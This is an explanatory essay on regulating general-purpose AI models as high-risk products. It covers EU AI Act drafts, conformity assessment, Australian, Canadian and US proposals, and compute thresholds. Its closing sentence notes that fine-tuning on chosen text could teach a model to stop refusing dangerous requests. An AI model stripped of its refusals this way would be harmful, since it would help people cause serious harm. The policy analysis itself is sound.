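# Treating general-purpose AI models as high-risk products: testing before release and monitoring of outputs

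## The idea in outline, and the product-safety law behind it

A general-purpose AI model is trained on a very large body of data and can do many different tasks, such as writing or translating a letter, summarising a court judgment, or producing working software. Companies build these models into many products, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app are the best known. Several governments have considered regulating the models much as they already regulate medical devices or machinery. They would treat a model as a product that can injure people, and its maker would have to show that it is safe enough before selling it.

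The idea is for a law to place general-purpose models in one class of high-risk products. A company would have to test a model against requirements set by the law before selling it. Checks on the model's outputs would continue after the sale for as long as anyone used it, so that someone could find and stop harmful results and report the serious ones. The Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which proposed mandatory rules for AI in high-risk settings, came close to this. Its ten "guardrails", which the law firm MinterEllison sets out in *Responsible use of AI*, include testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards and a formal procedure for showing that the product meets the rules.

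The debate's vocabulary and much of its difficulty come from European product law. The EU first conceived its 2024 AI Act as product-safety legislation, according to *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

### Model, system, provider, deployer

Article 3 of the Act sets two main conditions for a general-purpose model. It must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and others must be able to build it into a variety of other products. These conditions apply regardless of how the model reaches the market.

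Suppose a company trains a language model. The model is a very long list of numbers, with code that uses them to continue whatever text it is given. Hospital staff could do little with the model alone, so the company adds a page to type into, standing instructions about tone and subject, filters that block certain answers, and perhaps a link to a database of medicines. The result is a chatbot, which is an AI system. The European Commission counts even the interface as a component of the system, so almost any AI that an ordinary person uses is a system with a model inside it. A hospital then buys access to the chatbot, and its doctors use it to draft discharge letters.

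Whoever develops a model or a system and puts it on the market under their own name is its *provider*, whether or not they charge for it. Whoever uses a system in their own work is a *deployer*. A patient at home who asks the same chatbot about a rash is neither. In the example, the company is the provider of both the model and the chatbot, and the hospital is the deployer. Often, though, a separate software firm licenses the model from its developer and builds the chatbot. Each organisation then has only part of the information. The developer knows what data went into the model, the software firm knows its own filters and instructions, and only the hospital knows what its doctors type and what they do with the answers.

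People often confuse models with systems. The Australian paper itself described general-purpose models as "AI systems that could be used for a wide range of purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia quoted that passage in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* when it asked for clarity on the definitions. The difference affects testing because the chatbot has filters that the bare model lacks. A tester who questions the model and one who questions the chatbot may therefore reach opposite findings about the same underlying model.

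Some providers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download such an *open-weight* model, run it on their own computers and alter it. The provider cannot see what other people's copies produce or recall them.

### How the law handles an ordinary product

An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, reaches its users in the EU by much the same basic route as a toy or a lift. Since 2008, a common template called the New Legislative Framework has supplied the standard clauses for each sector's product law, as Ashton (2026) explains in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules*, from the British standards body BSI, traces many recent changes in the medical-device rules to the same framework.

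The maker first states the pump's *intended purpose*, which covers what drugs it will deliver, to which patients, who will operate it, and in what setting. Everything later depends on this statement because it determines which dangers are relevant. A pump for a staffed ward needs an alarm that a nurse will hear down the corridor, while one for home use needs controls that a tired relative cannot set wrongly.

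The law then sets broad *requirements*. A device must be safe and perform as its maker claims, but the statute does not give a permitted error in millilitres per hour. Such figures come from *standards*, technical documents written by committees of engineers, manufacturers and other interested parties. The British government's *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025) explains that a European standard becomes "harmonised" once the EU's Official Journal carries a reference to it, after which a maker can use it to show that a product meets the legal requirements. For a pump, a standard can fix how far the delivered dose may stray from the setting and how to measure the difference by setting the rate, collecting the fluid and weighing it.

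A product that follows the harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the law, which makes the remaining steps quicker and less burdensome, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). The standard is voluntary, but a maker who takes another route, or finds that no standard exists, carries the burden of proof, as the European standards body CEN notes in *The 'New Approach'*. Ashton reports that the Commission's own evaluation, in June 2025, drew attention to how slowly standards arrive and how narrow a group writes them. Some product laws therefore let the Commission issue "common specifications" as a fall-back.

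The maker must then show that the pump meets the requirements, a step called the *conformity assessment*. This covers bench tests, the design file, the hazard analysis and the factory's quality control. Makers of many low-risk products do all of this themselves, but for riskier products, including infusion pumps, an officially approved independent organisation called a *notified body* must examine the evidence. If the evidence is satisfactory, the maker signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the pump and may sell it anywhere in the EU.

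After the sale, the maker still has to collect reports of how the pump behaves in use and correct faults, and national *market surveillance authorities* can inspect products and order them off the market. In practice, these checks are limited. According to Ashton's briefing, authorities in the EU checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, and the Commission judged surveillance "insufficient". When authorities examined toys and small electronic goods from four large online marketplaces in the spring of 2025, 55% broke the rules, and 84% of the products tested in laboratories proved dangerous. The authorities had picked those goods because they expected problems, so the percentages do not describe the market as a whole, but they do suggest how much can get past a system that relies on makers to comply before sale. A 2022 evaluation had also found that the framework concentrates on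 the moment when a product first goes on the market. The evaluators were thinking of repaired and recycled goods, but this weakness matters more for software, which a company can change every week.

The AI Act applies the whole sequence to AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be legally classed as *high-risk* under the Act. A system qualifies if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that existing law requires an independent assessor to check, or if its use appears on a list in the Act. The Commission's web summary, *AI Act*, gives scoring exams, sorting CVs and credit scoring as examples of listed uses. The rules start to apply in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for the products.

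Serban and colleagues list seven requirements that the provider of a high-risk system must satisfy: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), a system is assessed after development, then registered in an EU database, covered by a signed declaration and sold. Authorities then watch the market, deployers report serious incidents, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. When the Act was still a draft, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, identified the assessment before sale and the provider's monitoring afterwards as its two primary enforcement mechanisms. They wanted legislators to turn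 the draft's vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards where providers assess themselves.

Many writers use "conformance testing" and "conformity assessment" for the same thing. *Conformity Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces an international standard that defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product fulfils specified requirements. Testing is one activity within it, along with inspection, certification and several others. But NIST's own pages also mix the two terms. *Conformance Testing*, by Gray, Goldfine and colleagues, warns that such testing cannot show whether one product is better than another, and a different NIST page repeats the warning almost word for word about conformity assessment. The *GLOSSARY of Conformance Terminology* from OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards,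 uses "conformity assessment" as another name for testing software. From here on, *conformity assessment* means the whole procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets the legal requirements, and a *conformance test* is a test within that procedure that measures a model against a stated requirement. Weighing the pump's fluid, for example, is a conformance test within the conformity assessment that the pump must go through to get its CE mark.

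### A law about uses, and a model without a single use

The first step of this sequence is hard to apply to a language model. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A pump's maker can specify this, but a language model's developer can say only that the model is for whatever people do with text. The same model may draft a discharge letter, mark an exam paper and help a bank score a loan applicant, and only the last two uses are on the high-risk list.

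Estimating the model's risk is no easier. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both depend on who is using the model and for what. For example, an invented detail is much more dangerous in a discharge letter, where a wrong dose may kill somebody, than in a wedding speech. Fry goes further and argues that "risk" is the wrong word for some AI technologies, because they present deep uncertainties in which nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. That seems too strong for a model that has been in use for a few years, since incident reports provide some basis for estimating both, but it is a fair description of a new model just before its release.

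The distinction between use and misuse also fails for general-purpose models. Under the Act, misuse is use outside the intended purpose, and providers should consider any misuse they can reasonably foresee. But a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, and if the product's purpose is to answer questions, both are using it as intended.

The Commission has tried to fit general-purpose chatbots into this scheme through draft guidelines. Under the draft, a chatbot is high-risk if its provider presents it as good for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses then count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising suggests otherwise. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission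 planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

Oddly, though, this approach can treat two chatbots differently even if they run on the same model and are equally able to rank job applicants. One may count as high-risk and the other not, because one company worded its sales material more carefully. Suppose the hospital's personnel office starts sorting applications with a chatbot whose provider had clearly ruled this out. The hospital has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, and under the same draft it may take on the duties of a provider. It would then be responsible for the data governance and technical documentation of a system built on a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

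Classifying the model itself as high-risk avoids these contortions, because the classification no longer depends on a use. The Australian Government considered this approach. According to the law firm Clayton Utz in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*, the government's paper offered principles for judging known or foreseeable uses and treated general-purpose models as a separate category. Another firm, Corrs Chambers Westgarth, explains in *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* that the government invited views on whether all such models should automatically count as high-risk, given that people might use them in contexts their designers never foresaw.

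EU legislators instead added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's original proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) describes the resulting law as regulating systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities. The most capable models fall into a separate systemic-risk class with its own duties. However, Serban and colleagues point out that the conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems. A general-purpose model can therefore go on sale in the EU without the procedure that an infusion pump has to pass.

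There is a good argument for regulating the model itself. One model can be used in thousands of products, a fault in it can reach all of them, and a hospital using one of those products is badly placed to find it. But the requirements are then harder to set. The pump's permitted error followed from its purpose, and a model without a specific purpose needs some other basis for its pass mark. Gray and colleagues write that there can be no conformance testing where a standard does not specify its criteria. Legislators could require that a model must not invent drug doses, discriminate between job applicants or help people build weapons. Each requirement needs its own test, and somebody would have to decide where the list stops and how often a model may fail each test and still be sold.

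## Versions of the proposal and what became of them

Since 2021, legislators in the EU, Australia, Canada and the United States have drafted rules that would require safety tests for general-purpose models before sale. Several drafts treated the models as high-risk products, but none of those has become law. The EU passed an AI Act that covers a narrower class of models and imposes lighter duties than its earlier drafts did.

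### Brussels from 2021 to April 2023

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by their use. The provider of a CV-sorting system would have to put it through a conformity assessment and monitor it after the sale. The developer of a general-purpose model would have neither duty, because a model with no predetermined use could not count as high-risk. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues pointed out in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023) that the draft implied such developers became responsible only if they themselves adapted the system for a high-risk use. Chatbots were hardly an issue at the time, and the proposal's 108 pages used the word "chatbot" once, according to the Reuters reporters Coulter and Mukherjee in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative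 AI* (2023).

The governments of the member states, which negotiate EU laws through the Council of the EU, agreed a very different common position in December 2022. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) added a chapter on "general purpose AI systems". If people might use such a system in a high-risk way, or build it into a high-risk product, it would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. This applied even if the provider released only a trained model and left its customers to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data).

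The Council's drafters also addressed the lack of an intended purpose. Wherever the high-risk rules mentioned an intended purpose, the provider of a general-purpose system was to read "possible use" as a high-risk system instead. This would have been hard to apply in practice because the possible uses of a language model include a large part of the high-risk list. A model used to draft a hospital's discharge letters would also have had to meet the requirements for marking exams, sorting CVs and scoring credit.

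The governments left that difficulty to the Commission, agreeing that general-purpose systems should meet the high-risk requirements before anyone had worked out what that would involve. Within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, the Commission would have to "specify and adapt" the requirements for these systems in implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under the member states' control. It would first have to consult, assess the likely effects and consider what was technically feasible.

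Under the Council of the EU's version, the provider would have carried out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body, and kept the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. After the sale, it would have had to run a monitoring system, defined as collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. But the list of duties for these providers left out the draft law's separate article on reporting serious incidents, so a provider would have had to look for harm without having to report it to the regulator. The Commission would also have designated EU testing facilities, which could give national authorities independent technical advice on request.

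The chapter did not apply to a provider that explicitly excluded every high-risk use in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

The European Parliament had yet to settle its own position, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, was spreading quickly. On 6 February 2023, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the co-rapporteurs leading the Parliament's work on the Act, circulated a new version of the list of high-risk uses. According to the business news site PYMNTS, which summarised a Euractiv report, it included AI-generated text that a reader could mistake for human writing. Under that version, text generators such as ChatGPT would have been classed as high-risk, requiring a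 conformity assessment before sale and monitoring by the provider afterwards.

Resemblance to human writing is a poor measure of danger, however. The description would have covered a chatbot's birthday greeting but might have missed a table of wrong medicine doses. On 26 April the German news service Table.Media, citing people close to the negotiations, reported that the rapporteurs had deleted the entry and that general-purpose systems would not be high-risk as such.

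Coulter and Mukherjee reconstructed that month's negotiations from interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. A small group of members had rewritten the rules on generative AI in 11 days, although Tudorache had told Reuters in February that the law would not cover the subject in depth. Svenja Hahn, another member, said that people inside and outside the Parliament had called for ChatGPT to be banned or classified as high-risk. She welcomed the compromise as "innovation-friendly" because it set requirements for transparency and quality instead.

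### The supporters' case

The brief by Gebru and colleagues, which appeared in the same month, is the fullest statement of the case for regulating the developers of general-purpose models. Its main authors came from the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which both research the social effects of AI, and from the Mozilla Foundation and Yale. The AI Now Institute counted more than 50 people and organisations as signatories. They wanted EU negotiators to make developers answerable for their models, from the collection of training data onwards, and to require "rigorous diligence, validation, and scrutiny" before release. They did not specifically ask for a conformity assessment.

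Gebru and colleagues argue that some harms originate before a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is adapted to a particular use. A model can pick up hostile descriptions of minorities from its training data, or memorise phone numbers, addresses and medical documents and later reproduce them. A company that fine-tunes the model, whether to screen job applicants or to write poetry, starts with whatever the model has absorbed. Gebru and colleagues therefore conclude that these harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself".

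The claim that downstream firms cannot fix such faults is slightly too strong. A firm that builds a chatbot can add a filter that blocks anything that looks like a phone number, whatever the model has memorised. But the firm cannot remove the number from the model, and without access to the training data it may not know which other private details to look for. It is much easier to defend the claim that downstream firms cannot fix such faults reliably, and that is enough for the argument.

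The brief also argues that the original developer can examine the training data and knows where its own evaluations have gaps, while its customers usually lack this access and knowledge. Many developers are also large companies that can pay for thorough testing, while the firms that use their models vary much more in size. If legal duties began only when somebody put a model to a particular use, the developer could profit from every product built on it without taking any responsibility, and would have a strong incentive to sell unbranded models for other companies to put their names on.

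For the same reason, the authors objected to the Council's exclusion clause. They argued that a developer could escape liability by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, leaving its customers liable for data and design choices that only the developer had made. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely make clear to people what happens to their data. They accepted that downstream firms should be responsible for the context in which they use a model.

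The paper called for scrutiny before release but warned that narrow methods could turn it into "a superficial checkbox exercise". Its example was facial recognition, where benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or images with a scoring method) were fairly mature. Even there, a system can score well overall and still do much worse on the faces of women or of people from racial minorities. For language models in 2023 there were few agreed methods of any kind, and no benchmark could cover every use. A test for harmful bias would have to cover many personal characteristics and several kinds of bias, and would differ from country to country. The paper asked for standard documentation of data and models as one step in a wider evaluation, and for civil society and independent researchers to help decide what the evaluation should contain.

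This warning is a problem for anyone who wants a conformance test, because such a test has fixed criteria, and the brief does not resolve it. Regulators could revise the tests often, or judge the developer's whole investigation instead of a score, but either approach reduces the certainty that makes a standard attractive to the maker of an infusion pump.

The paper also called for the law to cover far more than chatbots. Its examples of general-purpose AI included speech recognition, machine translation, and statistical models that a customer could adapt to predict health risks from hospital data or to allocate welfare benefits. Such a model may harm many people even if it is technically quite modest.

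### From foundation models to systemic risk

The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and wrote separate duties for *foundation models*, its name for large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Article 28b of its text set out what a developer would have to do before releasing a model. The developer would have to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have to involve independent experts in the evaluation and document any risks it could not remove. But the article did not require a conformity assessment of the model, and it did not give the developer the monitoring duty that providers of high-risk systems would have.

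The governments and the Parliament now had to reconcile their texts. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note for the governments' representatives, compares the two approaches. The governments' text regulated general-purpose *systems* that might end up in high-risk uses and left the Commission to set the requirements. The Parliament's text regulated the underlying *models* before they were built into systems, and put the requirements in the law itself. The Council's presidency judged that both sides had the same concerns, and on 28 November 2023 it proposed combining the two approaches.

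Under this draft, the provider of any general-purpose model would have to evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, keep records of its training and testing, and give downstream firms the information they needed to comply with the law. Models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU from a model's exceptional capabilities, would form a separate class. The draft presumed that a model had such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, and that it had a large effect on the market once at least 10,000 business users in the EU had registered for it. A provider whose model met either condition would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could argue that its model was an exception. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, secure the models against attackers, and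 track and report serious incidents. Providers could show that they complied by following a code of practice approved by the Commission.

The November draft kept part of the governments' earlier idea. If a customer could use a general-purpose system directly for even one high-risk purpose, the system's provider would have to name such uses in the instructions and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. Negotiators dropped that duty in the last round of talks, in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for models. They also narrowed the duty to evaluate models from all general-purpose models to those with systemic risk.

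The European Parliament (2024) summarises the result as specific rules for all general-purpose models and "more stringent requirements" for those whose "high-impact capabilities" could pose a systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously (adversarial testing). They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing these rules.

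These are real testing and monitoring duties, and they include reporting harm to a regulator, which the governments' 2022 text had left out. The provider of a systemic-risk model must test the model and deal with the risks it finds, but unlike a product-safety procedure, the Act does not set a result the model must reach. The class of systemic-risk models is also much smaller than the class Gebru and colleagues had in mind, since a modest model that helps allocate welfare benefits would fall well outside it.

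### What the EU postponed in July 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of them. The requirements for the listed high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because technical standards had arrived late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements.

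Providers of high-risk systems already on sale when the rules begin will have to comply only if they significantly change the system's design afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

The legislators did not change the starting date for general-purpose models, whose providers have had duties since August 2025. The EU's rules are therefore, for now, roughly the reverse of the Commission's 2021 plan. A company that sells a CV-sorting system built on a very capable model does not yet need a conformity assessment for the system, but the model's developer must already evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules in August 2026.

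The European Union also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a developer's own chatbot. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, law enforcement, banks and courts. When a system under the office's supervision is high-risk and the Act requires an outside assessor, the office is now responsible for testing it before sale and must delegate the work to notified bodies at the provider's expense.

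This will affect few products, although it sounds a lot like the original proposal. The amendments provide for outside assessors for only three of the listed uses: remote biometric identification, sorting people by biometric data, and emotion recognition. The developer of a chatbot that ranks job applicants would still assess it without an outside assessor.

The law also still contains a version of the disclaimer that Gebru and colleagues opposed. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, describe the known ways the system fails, and give the company access for testing. The provider is exempt from these duties if it had clearly specified that nobody was to change the system into a high-risk one.

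### Australia's proposal and its withdrawal

The Australian proposals paper of September 2024 came much closer to a single high-risk class. Its separate category was for "advanced, highly-capable" general-purpose models whose uses nobody could fully foresee. The government reasoned that by the time anyone could foresee a particular harm, it might be too late to prevent it.

The paper was less clear about which models it meant. Its definition, adapted from a Canadian bill, covered any model that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes, which would include many that are neither advanced nor highly capable. It later proposed applying the mandatory guardrails to all general-purpose models, but left this open in its consultation section by asking whether a better test would be training compute (for example, 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations) or the advice of a scientific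 panel.

Guardrail 4 covered both testing and monitoring. Before placing a model on the market, a developer would test it against "specific, objective and measurable performance metrics", which would depend on the model's foreseeable uses and their risks. The developer of a facial recognition system, for example, would measure its accuracy for different social groups. Developers of general-purpose models would have to carry out adversarial testing for dangerous capabilities, including unplanned ones. After release, organisations would systematically collect and analyse data on the system's behaviour to detect unintended effects or declining performance. Under another guardrail, deployers would report adverse incidents and significant failures to the developer, who could then improve the model.

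Guardrail 10 required a conformity assessment before sale and further ones at intervals. The organisation would need a new assessment straight away if a deployer retrained the system or any other change significantly affected its compliance. The Australian Government left open whether developers, independent assessors or public bodies would carry out the assessments, and noted that the choice might depend on how many qualified assessors were available. An organisation that passed would receive a certificate it could show to the public.

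The paper proposed applying the whole product-safety sequence to models, but it did not set a pass mark. Adversarial testing can show that a general-purpose model will help with a dangerous task under some conditions. The paper did not say how often that could happen before the model failed the test. It referred to international standards for testing methods and to guidelines that NIST was still developing.

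The government abandoned the mandatory guardrails in December 2025, when it published its National AI Plan. It said Australia already had strong laws, most of which apply whatever technology a company uses, and that existing regulators could enforce them in their own sectors. It would look for gaps in those laws instead of passing separate AI rules, and a new AI Safety Institute would test advanced systems and advise the regulators. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had advised ministers earlier that year to pause the guardrails until they had finished reviewing existing law. The government and the commission also wanted to avoid discouraging investment in AI and its use by businesses.

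This was a considerable change of position. In January 2024 the government had found a broad consensus that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough to prevent harm. Relying on existing laws does not completely contradict that finding, because those laws are binding. But the 2024 paper also noted that Australia had few rules aimed at the development of AI before a product reaches the public. Consumer and discrimination law mostly help people after something has gone wrong, and the separate category was proposed because of concern about acting too late.

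### Canada and the United States

Canada's draft had no threshold, and in that respect it went further than Australia's proposal. In November 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill already before Parliament. The amendments would have imposed rules on every general-purpose model. The Australian Government describes this approach as assuming that all such models are inherently high-risk. Developers would have had to assess foreseeable harms, test whether their safeguards worked, provide for human oversight and describe the system in plain language. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all government bills still before it.

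In the United States the proposals came mainly from individual senators. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for legislation under which companies developing advanced general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent body. To keep the licence, a company would have to test its models before release and report harmful incidents. The framework had no legal force.

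The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, a bill from November 2023, followed the older approach of classifying AI by use. It covered AI that makes decisions with legal effect and puts safety or constitutional rights at risk. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The same month, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the most capable models to report to the government.

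Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and bar developers from releasing these models unless they took part. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

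### The versions compared

| Version | What falls in the class | Testing before release | Monitoring afterwards | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, April 2021 | Systems with listed uses, but no general-purpose models | None for the model | None for the model | Amended in negotiations |
| Council of the EU, December 2022 | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | Provider's own assessment against adapted high-risk requirements | Provider reviews experience from use | Left out of the final Act |
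| Parliament's rapporteurs, February 2023 | Generators of text that could pass as human | Conformity assessment as for other high-risk systems | As for other high-risk systems | Deleted in April 2023 |
| European Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation models | Testing for foreseeable risks, with independent experts | No separate duty for the developer | Merged into the compromise |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Models with systemic risk | Evaluation and adversarial testing, with no set pass mark | Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
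| Canada, November 2023 | All general-purpose models | Assessment of foreseeable harms and tests of safeguards | Human oversight | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia, September 2024 | General-purpose models, possibly all of them | Adversarial testing and a conformity assessment | Continuous monitoring and repeated assessments | Abandoned in December 2025 |
| US Risk Evaluation bill, September 2025 | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Compulsory government testing programme | Developer supplies information on request | Not passed; lapses in January 2027 |

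## Deciding which models fall into the class

The drafts in Brussels, Canberra, Ottawa and Washington differed over which models to cover, from every general-purpose model to only those with the largest training runs. A law could also classify models by what they can do or how many people use them, or let a regulator pick them individually. These rules depend on different measurements, some of which nobody can make until the model is on sale.

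| Entry rule | What is measured | Who measures it | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every general-purpose model | Range of tasks the model can do | Provider | Roughly from the training plan, with certainty once the model works |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | Provider, from its own records | As an estimate, before training starts |
| Capability | Results on benchmarks and dangerous tasks | Provider or outside evaluator | Late in training or afterwards |
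| Users | Registered businesses or people | Provider | After release |
| Designation | Any evidence the regulator can gather | Regulator, with expert advice | Usually after release |

### Every general-purpose model

A rule that covers every general-purpose model still requires someone to decide which models are general-purpose. The AI Act's definition refers to a wide range of tasks but does not specify how wide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, therefore add a numerical rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's draft had suggested about 10<sup>22</sup>, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission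 raised the figure because its examples below 10<sup>23</sup> were research models from universities and non-profit groups.

Developers typically use about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train a model with a billion parameters (or weights), which is small enough to run on a phone. But a larger model does not always take more compute to train. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Another has 600 million parameters but falls above the threshold because its developer used 36 trillion.

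The Commission allows exceptions to the compute threshold in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a model below the threshold still counts if it can competently do many different things.

This rule is fairly hard to evade, since a provider would have to make its model narrower or pretend that it was narrower. But the rule covers too much. In the EU, crossing the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold mainly brings duties about documentation and copyright, so wrongly including a model means some extra paperwork for its provider. In a high-risk class, the same mistake would put a model that runs on a phone through the same conformity assessment as the model behind ChatGPT.

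### The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The EU reserves its testing duties for models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act's text as amended in July 2026, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is difficult to establish in advance, the article adds a presumption that any model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This threshold is a tenth of the figure in the negotiators' draft of November 2023. The July 2026 amendments did not change it, but the Commission can do so through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve.

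A developer can estimate the number of operations, C, with a short formula:

C = 6ND

D is the number of tokens in the training data, and N is the number of parameters that process each token, which in some models is only a fraction of the total. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four more calculate how to correct the parameter.

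Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The model falls within a rule that starts at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations but not one that starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. With the chip speed and 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in one example, 10,000 chips would finish this training run in about six weeks.

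The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, including fine-tuning as well as the main training run. The total also includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards. It excludes evaluations and failed experiments. If a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a process called *distillation*, the smaller model's total also excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

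The exclusion for distillation leaves a considerable gap. A developer could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a large model, not release it, and sell a distilled version whose own training took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup>. The smaller model might keep much of the larger one's ability.

The permitted margin of error is a lesser problem. Providers' estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in good faith may have used slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup>.

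### Notification and rebuttal

Under the final Act, as in the draft, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. Companies plan their compute before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total then. It may hear of a model months before anyone can test it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute during training and after release.

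A provider that claims an exception must make its case in the notification. It usually has to show that the model is much less capable than the most advanced models, using benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of those results. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission believes a model with good filters still poses the underlying risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the class, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

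This procedure works less well for a very capable model trained with little compute. Such a model is legally in the class because capability is the criterion. Yet the guidelines state that, until the Commission adopts further measures, only the compute threshold or a sufficiently large modification of a model already in the class can trigger a notification. The Commission would have to find highly capable models that meet neither condition itself.

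### When a modified model counts as new

Companies constantly adapt one another's models, so the law also needs a rule for when a company that adapts a model becomes responsible for the new version. The Commission treats everything the original provider does after the main training run starts as work on the same model, so the provider cannot restart the count by renaming an update.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> for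 any other general-purpose model.

A new provider that modifies an ordinary model has to document only its own changes. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the new provider takes on all the duties of that class, including notification.

The 200-billion-parameter model shows how rarely this will apply. A third of its training compute is 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, one 500,000th of that. But 10 million tokens is a lot of text, and a company could choose text that teaches the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

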